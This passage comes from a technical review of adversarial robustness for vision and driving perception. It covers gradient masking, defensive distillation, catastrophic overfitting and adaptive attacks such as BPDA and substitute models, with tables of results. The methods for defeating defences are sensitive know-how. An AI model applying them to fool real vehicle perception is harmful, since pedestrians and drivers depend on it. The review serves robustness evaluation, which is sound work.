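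Transformers have no clear advantage over convolutional networks once training is equal. In Awad and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a vision transformer was about 5 points more robust than ResNet-50. But Bai and colleagues found in 2021 that convolutional networks could match transformers when trained with the same methods. One of the changes they made to the convolutional networks was to replace ReLU with GELU. The convolutional backbone ConvNeXt-T, which worked well in Li and colleagues' detectors, also uses GELU, but it differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so the activation may explain only part of its lead. For transformers used as detectors, *Corrupting Attention* showed that attention gives attackers an extra target.

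### Combining several views

A patch that works from one angle may fail from another. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, built a system called REIN-EAD that moves its camera to get better views of an object. At each step, it does the following:

1. The backbone extracts features from the current view.
2. A transformer combines them with the features from earlier views and updates the prediction.
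3. A small policy network chooses the next camera movement.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, favours movements that make the prediction more accurate and more certain. The training data include precomputed patches, so the program does not have to run an attack for every update.

In CARLA, the team attached patches to the sides of 41 vehicle models to hide them from a small YOLOv5 detector. The patches covered 25% of the vehicle's bounding box in the first view. The table gives AP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. EoT optimises a patch over many viewpoints, SIB also disturbs the detector's internal features, UAP uses one patch for all vehicles, and AdvCaT produces camouflage in the colours of the surroundings. The PatchZero defence finds patches and blanks them out.

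| AP in CARLA | Clean | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 81.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| PatchZero, trained on adversarial patches | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

REIN-EAD lost almost no performance under any attack, including the camouflage that PatchZero mostly missed. It also outperformed the other defences on patch shapes it had not trained on. However, it was tested on the same vehicle models it had trained on, although in different places.

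Yang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the complete REIN-EAD system in CARLA. They did run one on a separate task, classifying scanned 3D objects, with a patch optimised to work over random camera movements. It succeeded 29% of the time against REIN-EAD, while the other attacks succeeded at most 4.3% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the rival defences succeeded 45% to 100% of the time, so REIN-EAD still performed better than they did. An adaptive attack would probably also lower its near-perfect CARLA scores.

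A stronger attack would compute gradients through every view and camera movement. On face recognition, Yang and colleagues managed this for EAD, a four-step predecessor of REIN-EAD, but ran out of memory for the 16-step REIN-EAD. When the aim was to avoid recognition, the attack with exact gradients succeeded against EAD 15.8% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the approximation with random movements. Yang and colleagues suggest that the exact gradients vanished or exploded over the sequence. If so, the result of the attack through the full pipeline is weak evidence of the true worst case, even for EAD.

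Part of the benefit comes from seeing the object from more than one angle. In face recognition, random camera movement reduced the success rates of three attacks from about 100% to between 4% and 8%. A fourth attack, designed to work across viewpoints, still succeeded 77% of the time, and the learned system helped most against this attack.

A car cannot move its camera as REIN-EAD does. In CARLA, the camera could swing up to 60 degrees to either side of the vehicle and from 5 to 35 degrees above it. When a car approaches a parked vehicle 3.5 metres to the side of its path, the viewing angle grows from 10 degrees at 20 metres to 35 degrees at 5 metres. At 30 mph, the car covers that distance in about a second. For a vehicle directly ahead, the angle hardly changes. A car can still combine frames as it drives, but it gets fewer useful views, often late.

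The failures Yang and colleagues list come from object classification. When a patch covered the face of a green doll, the system kept labelling the doll as broccoli because other views did not reveal enough of what the patch hid. The system was also uncertain about a half-eaten apple with a patch.

### Does training on several tasks add robustness?

Driving networks often share one backbone between tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation. Mao and colleagues argued that this sharing itself makes the networks more robust. An attacker who wants to raise the average loss of M tasks uses the average of the M task gradients, which partly cancel when they point in different directions. For independent gradients of equal typical size, the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four tasks halve it. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, four tasks reduce it only to 79% of its single-task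 size, and identical tasks do not reduce it at all.

The proof assumes a very small perturbation with an l2 budget, equal task weights and gradients that average to zero. It also assumes an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks at once. An attacker who only wants to erase a pedestrian from the segmentation can ignore depth, so the cancellation does not apply.

Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on single tasks. On Cityscapes, at a budget of 4/255, a network trained only on segmentation had an mIoU of 48.6 on clean images and 10.2 under 100-step PGD. Adding image reconstruction as a second task raised these scores to 49.6 and 11.2. Under Houdini, an attack that targets mIoU directly, the score rose from 5.0 to 6.2. These gains of about one point left the network too weak to be usable, but the benefit was larger with adversarial training, where adding depth estimation raised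 mIoU from 42.0 to 43.3 on clean images and from 17.1 to 19.5 under Houdini.

In 2020, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt trained a network to segment Cityscapes images while also learning to estimate depth from unlabelled video. They reported that the joint training improved segmentation on clean images, under noise and under standard gradient attacks.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated Mao and colleagues' study on a larger scale, with 935 combinations of 11 tasks on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes. They confirmed that extra tasks helped under l2 budgets, but found no reliable benefit under the usual per-pixel budget, especially above 4/255. With the larger backbones ResNet50 and ResNet152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task.

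They argue that the vulnerability of each task matters more than the number of tasks. In their experiments, adding segmentation to the attacked tasks often caused most of the increase in vulnerability. They then tried task weights that earlier researchers had tuned for clean performance. The table shows how much the depth error rose under attack, as a multiple of the clean error, so lower is better. WGD, their own adaptive attack, adjusts each task's share of the gradient as it proceeds.

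| Attack | Depth only | Depth and segmentation, equal weights | Depth and segmentation, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 25 steps | 5.61 | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| Auto-PGD | 23.88 | 17.17 | 18.27 |
| WGD | 13.57 | 12.86 | 12.66 |

Under PGD, tuning the weights seemed to remove more than three-quarters of the damage, but under Auto-PGD and WGD it made almost no difference. Ghamizi and colleagues attribute the false gain to gradient masking. They may be right, but Auto-PGD also did four times as much damage as PGD to the network trained on depth alone, so PGD was a weak test even without special weighting.

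Some benefit remained under Auto-PGD. Adding segmentation still reduced the rise in depth error from 23.88 to 17.17, and every main task had at least one second task that helped. The paper suggests testing combinations on a smaller backbone first to save compute, since their vulnerability on ResNet18 correlated strongly (0.94) with that on ResNet50.

These results weaken the general claim that more tasks mean more robustness, but they do not refute Mao and colleagues' best driving result. Ghamizi and colleagues avoided Cityscapes because they considered it too uniform, and their networks had no adversarial training. *GAT* (2023) gives some support for combining multiple tasks with adversarial training. It adds carefully chosen auxiliary tasks and reports 56.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, higher than eight other adversarial training methods. For a car that needs both segmentation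 and depth anyway, joint adversarial training adds little design work, but Mao and colleagues' gain of 2.4 points still needs testing with Auto-PGD or WGD on street scenes.

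## How gradient masking arises and why it misleads

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because one exists and the attack did not find it. Only the first case shows robustness, but a weak test gives both the same score. Gradient masking makes the second case common because gradient-based attacks lose the signal that leads them to errors. Some defences mask gradients by design, but masking can also develop unintentionally during training. Ordinary parts of a driving system hide gradients even when there is no defence.

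### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable on an image, while a failure leaves all the untried perturbations open.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 road signs correctly and an attack fools it on 30 of them. Its accuracy under attack is 70%, and its true worst-case accuracy is between 0% and 70%. The true figure is probably close to 70% if the attack is strong and the gradients are useful, but it can be 0% if the gradients are masked.

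Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the same point about distances. An attack that succeeds gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the network, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound. CLEVER is a score that estimates this lower bound from gradients at random points near the image. To defeat it, Goodfellow put a staircase function in front of the network:

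h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

Suppose a layer added to the front of a network rounds each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to the next of 255 levels. The picture looks the same and the network stays as vulnerable as before. But the layer's output is flat between levels, so practically every gradient sampled by CLEVER, a measure of robustness, is zero, and the network scores as highly robust. A later paper on the method, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), argues that sampling many perturbed images probably avoids masking confined to a small area around the original image, but accepts that layers with no usable gradient, like this one, remain a concern.

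### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

The term "gradient masking" goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The label never changes gradually, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original anyway.

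*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and distinguished three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to a multiple of 17, which leaves 16 levels. All values from 94 to 110 become 102, so the gradient for a pixel at 100 is zero. But if an attacker lowers that pixel by 7, to 93, the defence rounds it to 85, and the network's input changes by 17.

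Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it processes an image. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 3 under half of these choices and lowers it by 1 under the other half. On average it raises the loss by 1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. A gradient from a single random choice points the wrong way half the time, but an average over ten choices does so only about 5% of the time.

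Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of calculations, such as a generative model that redraws it step by step. These gradients are not much use to an attack. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about two ten-billionths of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 per step makes it grow about 80-million-fold.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the random choices broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table gives some of the results. The two thermometer rows and PixelDefend are for CIFAR-10, and the others are for ImageNet.

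| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (best of five) | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (generative model) | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

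The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The remaining two of the nine used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for them. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' network, kept 47% accuracy.

Thermometer encoding shows that masking can also damage a defence that would otherwise work. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Adversarial training on top of this gave 30% accuracy under the new attack, clearly less than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was weak against the encoding, so the network was trained on weak examples. In the designers' own tests, a transfer attack had reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because a white-box attacker, who knows the model, should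 do at least as well as a transfer attacker, who does not.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is an early defence that seemed to stop nearly every attack. It works through the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns the raw scores (logits) z into probabilities. A temperature T controls how sharp these probabilities are:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The defence has four steps:

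1. Engineers train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. The teacher labels the training images with probabilities, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Engineers train a second network of the same size on these labels, again at T = 100.
4. They use the second network at T = 1.

During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. This division is removed at test time, so the logits stay large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found that this sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

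The effect on the gradient is easiest to see with two classes. The cross-entropy loss has a slope of p − 1 with respect to the correct logit, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its slope with respect to the wrong logit is the wrong class's probability. The table shows what happens when training multiplies a lead of 4 by T, in the 32-bit arithmetic that most software uses.

| Lead of the correct class at test time | Probability of the wrong class | Slope, correct logit | Slope, wrong logit |
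|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (ordinary training) | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| 40 (T = 10) | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 400 (T = 100) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the correct class's logit leads by 40, the class's probability is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to that logit becomes exactly 0. The slope for the wrong logit is tiny but not zero. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient might still work, but one that takes steps in proportion to the gradient would hardly change the input. Beyond a lead of about 104 (or 88 on hardware that rounds the very smallest numbers to zero), both slopes are exactly 0.

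Defensive distillation, like the scaled-up scores in the previous section, leaves the decision boundary where it was, but its early test results looked excellent. On handwritten digits, raising the temperature cut the success rate from 91% to 0.5% for an attack that changes a few chosen pixels. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

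Carlini and Wagner undid the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. With this and two smaller changes, the pixel attack made the distilled network give digits a chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network more robust to this attack.

Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), bypasses the softmax and attacks the logits directly. The attack reduces

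f(x′) = max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ)

where κ sets how far the target class should lead. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the slopes of this function larger instead of smaller, so there is nothing to vanish. The attack succeeded on every image tested, on digits and on CIFAR-10. On the digits, the temperature had practically no correlation with the size of perturbation needed (−0.05). The distilled CIFAR-10 network did need a larger change per pixel, on average about 6/255 instead of 3/255, but both are below the usual budget of 8/255.

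Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of the gradient sign attack gets past distillation.

### How single-step training learns to spoil its own attack

Networks can also develop masked gradients without any component that hides them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens in single-step adversarial training. Training lowers the loss on images that a single-step attack has altered. A network can have a low loss on these images because no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or because the loss surface bends so sharply near each image that the attack produces a harmless perturbation and misses the harmful ones. The network's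 weights affect the attack as well as the defence, so training can reach a low loss by making the attack worse.

Tramèr and colleagues found this bending in an Inception v3 network that another team had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack. They compared the directions of single-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients had not vanished and were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in the wrong direction.

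Transfer attacks exposed the weakness. A single-step attack computed on the adversarially trained network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while the same attack computed on four other networks caused 35% to 36%. On the ordinary Inception v3, the white-box attack was stronger, as is normal, with an error rate of 69.6% compared with at most 43.8% for transferred attacks.

In experiments on small images, such as those by Wong and colleagues, the masking often appears suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks with and without catastrophic overfitting against several attacks at 8/255, including SPSA, which estimates the direction of attack from the network's outputs and doesn't need its gradients.

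| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, healthy | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary training with clipped gradients | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

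A tester who saw only the clean and FGSM results would prefer the collapsed network to the healthy one. Testing with PGD reveals the collapse immediately, but PGD is not always enough to detect masking. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, lost only 18 points under PGD and then another 34.5 under AutoAttack. Gomes therefore treats masking as a matter of degree.

The row with clipped gradients comes from a network that had no adversarial training. Its developer had only limited the size of the gradients used to update its weights. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found a similar side effect in differentially private training, which clips these gradients and adds noise so that the network reveals less about individual training images. With some settings, PGD's success rate against one small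 digit classifier stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. A second architecture did not show this effect with the same settings.

### What happens during the collapse, and what prevents it

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. The more frequent records show much of the fall within 100 batches:

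| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity of the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed, so even an iterative attack can fail to reveal the loss of robustness if it uses too few steps.

Pan argues that the training loss barely changes when the network collapses. He moved the weights in a straight line from a running average of their recent values, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its value. Gradient descent therefore does almost nothing to return the weights to their robust values. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*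 (2026) proposes a different account, in which the network overfits to the perturbation as it would to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that determines the label. This fits a result from Gomes, in which a network trained with FGSM at 16/255 correctly labelled 71.0% of clean images but 88.5% of images under the same FGSM attack, as if the perturbation helped to identify the class. Both accounts could be right, since the backdoor account concerns what the network learns and Pan's concerns why training does not correct it.

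Most remedies change the starting point of the attack or penalise a curved loss surface. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, running each method three times. The table shows average accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Method | What it changes | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | – | 43.0% | 37.3% | 33 min |
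| Random start (Wong and colleagues) | Starts from noise within the budget | 49.2% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | Starts from stronger noise | 53.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | Penalises gradients that change direction nearby | 53.6% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| ELLE | Penalises departures from a straight line | 50.7% | 32.5% | 49 min |
| NuAT | Penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs | 55.3% | 50.1% | 49 min |
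| PGD training with averaged weights | Uses a multi-step attack | 55.1% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM training does better here than a collapsed network would because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that scored best under PGD on held-out images, which may predate the collapse. Random starts help, but their results varied by about 5 points between runs. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, addresses the bending directly but takes almost as long as PGD training. N-FGSM achieves nearly the same accuracy in a third of the time.

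ELLE's AutoAttack score had a standard deviation of 25 points over its three runs, so at least one run probably ended with almost no robustness. Its ten-step PGD score varied by only 3.5 points. Selecting a network by its PGD score, as the benchmark does, can therefore yield one with masked gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to train on added adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose strength the network in training cannot influence. This gave strong protection against transfer attacks on ImageNet, as intended, but the result is weaker evidence of protection against a white-box attacker. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Half the runs of his training method on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it, although four runs cannot exclude a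 collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights also lose their robustness.

### Where a driving pipeline loses gradients

An undefended perception system contains several steps that a gradient cannot pass through. These steps are harmless in normal use, and developers train the network without most of them. They cause problems when a tester attacks the complete system, from the camera frame to the final list of objects.

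The camera, the first stage of the pipeline, outputs pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the test software includes this rounding, it creates the same flat steps as Goodfellow's staircase, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Small steps can fail even with a good gradient. If the software rounds the image after every step of 0.4, a pixel at 100 goes to 100.4 and then back to 100. Rounding still gives almost no real protection at a budget of 8/255, because whole-number changes to pixel values survive it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value was enough to give ImageNet photographs any chosen label.

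The network itself may also run at low numerical precision to save time and power. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) tested the extreme case, binarised networks, in which the gradients with respect to the image saturate. Ordinary PGD could not reduce their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero at any step size with perturbations of up to 8/255, but modified versions of the attack did.

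A detector applies its confidence threshold after the detection head. With a threshold of 0.5, stop signs scored at 0.90 and 0.60 both stay on the list, so a loss that counts the listed signs has a slope of zero at both scores. The gradient therefore gives an attack no indication that lowering the score to 0.60 is progress. The loss also excludes candidate boxes below the threshold, so it gives no guidance to an attack that tries to create a false object by raising a score from 0.45 to 0.55. Part of the effect is real tolerance, since the sign is still detected after a perturbation lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.60. But the test overstates robustness when the attack misses another perturbation within the budget that would have lowered the score to 0.40.

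Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes, which hides their gradients from an attack. Suppose two boxes cover the same pedestrian, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78. The system keeps only the first, so only its score has a gradient. When the attack lowers that score to 0.70, the system keeps the other box instead. With dozens of candidate boxes around one pedestrian, a short attack may use all its steps replacing one box with the next. Attacking all the raw scores together, before suppression, avoids this.

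Many LiDAR detectors divide space into grid cells (voxels), which causes the same problem in three dimensions. If the cells are 20 cm wide and the detector records only whether each one contains a point, a point at 10.19 metres can move anywhere between 10.00 and 10.20 without any effect, so its gradient is zero. Moving it 2 cm to 10.21 empties one cell and may fill another. Detectors that also record a point's position within its cell do have a gradient, but only up to the cell's edge.

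A careless test counts all of these failures as robustness. If the attack returns the frame unchanged, the score under attack equals the clean score and the detector appears perfectly robust. Li and colleagues' attack on the training loss reduced an undefended Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO from 62.2 to 0.1, but a test whose gradient failed to propagate back from the final boxes could have given 62.2 under attack as well.

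### What masking does achieve

Masking makes a model harder to attack with methods that follow its gradients. An attacker who has the weights must notice the problem and adapt the method, which may then need more steps or an average over random choices. Athalye and colleagues consider this extra work of little importance, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds per image to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

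Other attackers don't use the target's gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on labels they got by querying the target, then made adversarial examples on the substitute. Defensive distillation blocked FGSM when it was applied directly to the distilled network, but examples from the substitute succeeded at every distillation temperature they tested. They also attacked a digit classifier trained on FGSM examples with a maximum pixel change of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attacks used a change of 0.3, they succeeded 10% of the time directly and 39% through the substitute. When the classifier was also trained at 0.3, both rates were about 1%, so training with larger changes had removed errors instead of hiding them.

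Using a substitute built with only 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues altered digits so that a classifier hosted by Amazon misread 96% of them and one hosted by Google misread 89%. The classifiers were simple and the changes to the digits were large. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which covers language models on small devices, describes the same approach to attacking low-precision networks, in which the attacker works on a full-precision copy whose smooth gradients roughly match the target's.

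For a car, masking mostly hinders attackers who use the model's own gradients, whereas someone at the roadside normally starts from a substitute model. Querying a moving car is slow, because each query means placing an object in front of it and observing the reaction, but an attacker who buys the same perception unit can run the queries on a bench. Masking might delay someone who has extracted the weights and relies on standard tools, though the main change those tools needed to work against defensive distillation was dividing the logits by the temperature T.

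## How to test whether robustness is real

A tester can often detect gradient masking by comparing the results of different attacks, because some combinations should not occur if every attack works properly. But a defence can pass all these comparisons and still mask its gradients, so a convincing test also needs attacks built for that defence. Only a mathematical certificate can prove that no attack within a stated limit will succeed, and the certificates available for object detectors cover a narrow set of attacks.

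### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. PGD can correct its direction after every step, so if FGSM beats it, PGD has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do.
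- Accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation has no limit. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they should rarely succeed where a good gradient attack fails.
- A larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker. A budget of 16/255 includes every perturbation within 8/255 and many more, so accuracy should fall clearly.

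Testers often also check whether adding steps to an attack finds more errors, but that result is harder to interpret. Extra steps stop helping when the attack is stuck or has already found nearly all the errors. The lack of improvement is suspicious mainly when a different attack still finds more errors.

Suppose a developer tests a road-sign classifier on 100 images and gets these invented results:

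| Attack | Budget | Signs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 58 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 66 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 16/255 | 41 |
| PGD, 200 steps | No limit | 0 |
| Transfer attack | 8/255 | 49 |
| 100,000 random points per image | 8/255 | 91 |

FGSM does more damage than PGD, and a transfer attack does more damage than either. Both results are signs of gradient masking. The other checks show no further signs, provided that PGD also fooled the classifier on the three images where random sampling succeeded.

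The developer should not report 66% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack. The transfer attack fooled the classifier on 45 signs and FGSM on 36. If 10 of those 36 withstood the transfer attack, combined accuracy is 39%. Even 39% is only an upper limit until the developer finds out why PGD failed.

Two signs also appear in Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence that lost much of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack in Gomes's tests. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, whereas doubling it lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy from 29.5% to 8.0%. Even with no limit on the perturbation, PGD left the defence with 4% accuracy.

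### A masked defence that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their checklist might not cover every case of gradient masking. Many defence designers still treated passing it as proof that their gradients were not masked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Popovic and colleagues use the example of parametric noise injection (PNI), a defence that adds random noise inside the network every time it processes an image. Training sets the strength of the noise. According to the original PNI paper, the defence shows none of the five signs. Popovic's team added PNI to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked the network with ordinary PGD, which computes each gradient from one random draw of the noise, and with an adapted version that averages the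 gradient over 25 draws.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 2/255, no noise | 82.9 | 65.4 | – |
| Budget 2/255, PNI | 83.2 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| Budget 4/255, no noise | 78.1 | 50.9 | – |
| Budget 4/255, PNI | 82.0 | 60.6 | 44.5 |

At 4/255, the noise seemed to raise robust accuracy by almost 10 points but actually lowered it by more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tested five versions of PNI at both budgets, and all of them did worse than the network without noise when the attack used averaged gradients.

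The checklist probably misses PNI because the noise blurs the gradient without destroying it. PGD still beats FGSM and transfer attacks, and a larger perturbation budget still helps the attacker. Each check compares two results, so a fault that moderately weakens both attacks can leave their order unchanged. Popovic and colleagues took the checklist result from the PNI paper and did not repeat the checks on their own networks. Their main conclusion still seems right: the checks can reveal masking but cannot rule it out. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the test, but acknowledge that even this may miss some cases.

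Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, used the checklist in the way Popovic and colleagues criticise. They trained a classifier on images altered to resemble the style and content of another class, and reported 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at 8/255. As evidence against masking, they showed that PGD beat FGSM, that white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, and that accuracy fell as the budget grew. They noted a similar decline for an earlier defence, Feature Scattering. The similarity does little to rule out masking, because in Gomes's tests Feature Scattering kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. Naseer and colleagues' defence may still be sound, but these checks do not establish it.

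### Measuring the degree of masking

Gomes proposes numerical measures to replace the yes-or-no checks. One is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which the previous section used to show how single-step training misdirects gradients. Another compares the perturbations from successive PGD steps, which point in roughly the same direction if the gradient is informative but keep changing direction if it is misleading. For a third, the linearisation error, Gomes uses the gradient to predict the network's score for its chosen class at a perturbed image, then divides the size of the prediction error by the size of the actual score.

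The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The first column of numbers is accuracy under FGSM minus accuracy under AutoAttack, a difference Gomes uses as a sign of gradient masking.

| Network | FGSM minus AutoAttack (points) | FGSM–PGD similarity | Similarity of PGD steps | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 7.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 37.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |
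| Clipped gradients | 54.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 |
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 |
| Ordinary training | 28.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 4.03 |

The two similarity measures followed the gap in accuracy most closely and take much less computation than AutoAttack. They also place Adversarial Interpolation between the sound and the collapsed networks, which a yes-or-no test cannot do.

However, the ordinary network scores as badly as the collapsed one, even though it has no defence and PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. Low similarity therefore suggests masking only when a network seems robust. Scores also vary with architecture, so a tester needs to compare against a robust network of the same design. Gomes tested only CIFAR-10 classifiers, and none of them added noise at test time as PNI does, so the measures might miss that kind of masking too.

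### Building an attack for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defence under test. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed, though not always to zero. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, but the team needed no new techniques.

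One of these techniques, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps that block the gradient. Athalye and colleagues introduced it. BPDA uses the real step to compute the network's output but replaces it with a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. Against the defence in the previous section that rounds pixel values to multiples of 17, BPDA computes the gradient as if rounding left each pixel unchanged. If the network's loss rises as the rounded pixel gets darker, the attack keeps darkening the original pixel until the rounded value drops to the next level.

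BPDA usually needs more iterations than PGD does on an ordinary network, because its gradients are approximate. It also fails if the stand-in differs too much from the operation it replaces, so Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating it as a general solution.

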